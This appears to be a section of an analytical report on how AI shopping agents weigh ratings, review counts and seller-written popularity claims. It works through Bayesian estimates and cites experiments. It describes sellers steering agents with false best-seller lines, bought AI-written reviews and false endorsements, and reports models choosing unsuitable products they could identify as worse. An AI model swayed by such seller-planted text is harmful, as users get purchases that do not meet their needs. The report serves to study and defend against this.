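In ordinary pairs, the ratings differed by at most half a star, yet o4 Mini was 81 percentage points more likely to choose the higher-rated product. Among 30 people who made the same kind of choice, the difference was 5 points and could have been due to chance. The ratings were not randomly assigned to the products, so other product qualities may explain part of the models' preference.

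The added lines had most influence when the products differed in little else. These are their average effects, in percentage points:

| | Ordinary pairs | Same rating | Same rating and price |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 13.4 | 21.7 | 53.3 |
| o3 | 7.7 | 18.7 | 48.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 37.2 | 43.8 | 55.9 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 0.5 | −2.0 | 0.0 |

The averages cover all ten lines, including expert endorsements and special offers, but the best-seller line was the third most effective. The lines did not affect GPT-4.1 Nano because it nearly always chose the first product. People's choices shifted by 9.9 points in ordinary pairs, so GPT-5 and o3 shifted about as much as people did in those pairs. Holding rating and price fixed isolates the effect of a popularity claim. But it also makes the claim a tie-breaker, much as in Schuster's experiment with invented facts, and real shops seldom offer products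 so closely matched.

### 4.8 stars from 5 reviews, or 4.6 from 5,000

Suppose one kettle has 4.8 stars from 5 reviews and another has 4.6 stars from 5,000. A shopper wants to estimate each kettle's true rating, meaning the average it would settle at after a very large number of honest reviews. Before seeing the listings, she expects a kettle's true rating to be about 4.3, and gives this expectation as much weight as 20 reviews. That weight is right if single reviews have a standard deviation of 1 star and the true ratings of kettles have one of about 0.22, because 1² ÷ 0.22² is roughly 20. Her estimate is then:

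(20 × 4.3 + number of reviews × average rating) ÷ (20 + number of reviews)

This gives (86 + 24) ÷ 25 = 4.40 for the first kettle and 4.60 for the second. She should buy the second, though there is roughly a one in six chance that the first is better.

The review count matters because five reviews are weak evidence of a product's quality. For the same reason, a high count is evidence against a badly rated product. A kettle with 3.8 stars has an estimated true rating of 4.20 if the average comes from 5 reviews, but 3.80 if it comes from 5,000. A model that simply favoured popular products would wrongly prefer the kettle with 5,000 reviews. Allouah and colleagues' formula gives the review count the same weight whatever the rating, so it can't show whether the models made this mistake.

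Their estimates do allow another comparison. The table varies the number of reviews behind the 4.8-star rating and shows the odds that each model would choose the 4.6-star kettle with 5,000 reviews instead, if the two were otherwise equal:

| Reviews behind the 4.8 stars | Estimated true rating | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.40 | 6.6 to 1 | 31 to 1 | 11 to 1 |
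| 50 | 4.66 | 2.5 to 1 | 5.7 to 1 | 3.4 to 1 |
| 500 | 4.78 | about even | about even | about even |

When the 4.8-star kettle has 5 reviews, the models and the shopper agree. At 50 reviews, she should slightly prefer it, while all three models would still favour the other kettle. At 500, she should clearly prefer it, but the models would be close to indifferent. The models therefore seem to give a large review count more weight than the extra certainty about the rating justifies.

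This test is rough because the formula assumes that every doubling of the count has the same effect, and differences this large may go well beyond those in the experiment. A long sales record can also be an advantage in itself, for instance if it makes spare parts easier to find.

### Empty phrases and informative ones

"Loved by thousands" gives a shopper no average rating and no comparison with other products. Beside a count of 5,000 reviews, it adds practically nothing. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measured how much such phrases are worth to a model. They paired products with the same price, rating, number of ratings and specifications, added a sentence to one, and raised its price until the model chose it only half the time. They balanced the order of the products. For GPT-4o choosing headphones, the sentences were worth these price premiums:

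| Added sentence | Premium |
|---|---|
| "Each unit has a printed serial number on the housing." | 2.0% |
| "A product that people love." | 1.1% |
| "A popular choice." | 0.7% |
| "Chosen by over 1,000 customers." | 1.3% |
| "Our best-selling model, chosen by over 10,000 customers." | 12.9% |
| "The #1 best-selling model, chosen by over 100,000 customers." | 21.4% |

The empty phrases were no more informative than the serial number, and the claim of 1,000 customers may not have been either. In the prompt that Buecheler and colleagues publish, both products already show 4,400 ratings, so a reader would assume at least that many buyers. A claim to be the best-selling model does add information. GPT-4o's responses therefore fit a sensible reading of the listings, although the stronger sentences changed both the wording and the number of customers at the same time.

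Wording alone could also sway GPT-4o. It accepted a 22.3 per cent premium for a product described as "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" over one described as "1 out of 10 buyers returns it", although the two descriptions are equivalent.

When prices were equal, GPT-4o chose the product with the serial number about as often as the one with 10,000 customers, nearly 100 per cent of the time in both cases. An experiment that only counts choices between evenly matched products can make an irrelevant sentence look as persuasive as a strong popularity claim. This may explain some of the large effects in Cherep's evenly matched pairs, but not all of them, because the models chose a product less often when the added line contained bad news about it.

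The claim of 10,000 customers was worth a price premium of 13.4 per cent to Llama 3.3 70B but only 1.8 per cent to Claude Sonnet. Such premiums also depend on how sensitive a model is to price. Amazon's Nova Micro still preferred the best seller at more than twice the price, but it also chose the more expensive of two identical products 44 per cent of the time when their prices differed by 10 per cent.

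Mentioning a product can also make a model more likely to choose it. In *Reading Too Much into Context* (2026), five models read a review about features irrelevant to a stated rule, then chose the product that met the rule. A review of the worse product made all five more likely to choose it, even if the review was critical. Changing which product the review discussed shifted the probability of a choice by 16.9 percentage points, while changing criticism to praise shifted it by 2.2. A popularity claim might likewise work partly by drawing attention to a product.

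### When sellers write or buy the signal

A best-seller claim loses its value as evidence of quality when any seller can make it. Suppose a shop has 1,000 products, 500 of them good, and 80 of its 100 genuine best sellers are good. If only those 100 carry the claim, a product that carries it has a 0.80 probability of being good. If sellers then add the claim to a third of the other products, regardless of quality, another 300 products carry it, 140 of them good. The probability falls to 220/400, or 0.55, barely above the 0.50 for a product picked at random. A model that still treated the claim as strong evidence would be wrong, even if it had been right before.

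Review counts are harder to fake than a written claim of popularity, but sellers can buy reviews. *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'* (2025) found that neither people nor models could tell AI-written reviews from real ones. If the seller of the 4.8-star kettle bought 45 five-star reviews, the shopper's estimate for it would rise from 4.40 to 4.79, above her estimate for the better kettle. Her formula corrects for small samples but is reliable only if the reviews are honest.

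False popularity claims can do the most harm when one product is clearly unsuitable. In *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) attached claims such as "Sold more than 10k+ items in last month" to products that missed one of the user's requirements. They report that in shopping, hiring and research paper review, models frequently chose options with false endorsements or similar additions, even though they could identify the best one. If shopping agents buy a product because of a false best-seller claim, their purchases may eventually make the claim true, through the same feedback as in the music market.

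Honest sellers may gain little from giving facts instead of popularity claims. In *Advertising to Agents* (2026), AI agents choosing software tools gave checkable claims no more weight than praise. The paper argues for fixing this in the directories where providers list their tools. An online shop could similarly publish its own sales figures and keep popularity claims out of sellers' descriptions. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) instead proposes penalties for AI merchants. When a merchant's reputation and sales fall, it receives a note to undo whatever it changed in its last listing.

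### Warning the models

Filandrianos and colleagues told the models to be unbiased and to consider only the product's characteristics and the user's request. The rewritten popularity claims still led Claude 3.5 Sonnet to recommend three coffee machines 13.0 points more often and Claude 3.7 Sonnet to recommend seven machines 37.9 points more often. The researchers didn't mention popularity in the instruction, though, and a model could easily count being a best seller as one of a product's characteristics.

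More specific instructions had much more effect. When Cherep and colleagues told six models that the user didn't trust experts' recommendations, expert endorsements had almost no influence and occasionally made the models less likely to choose a product. When another user profile said that the user gave little weight to other customers' opinions, ratings influenced the models less and price influenced them more. But this instruction would also lead a model to disregard an honest rating of 4.6 stars from 5,000 reviews. Hussain and Nielbo's remedies for conformity had the same drawback, reducing the influence of useful opinions along with misleading ones.

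In Allouah's shopping experiment, telling models to ignore position and prioritise price weakened the influence of the "Overall Pick" label. The instruction made the models more sensitive to price but gave them no reason to doubt the label.

None of these instructions told the models that a seller had written the popularity claim and nobody had checked it. Telling them might help, since in *Copies Are Not Confirmations* a note about where reports came from stopped Gemini Pro from accepting repeated falsehoods. Researchers could test this by attributing the same best-seller claim either to the seller or to the shop's audited sales records. A model that uses popularity as evidence should respond much more strongly to the audited claim.
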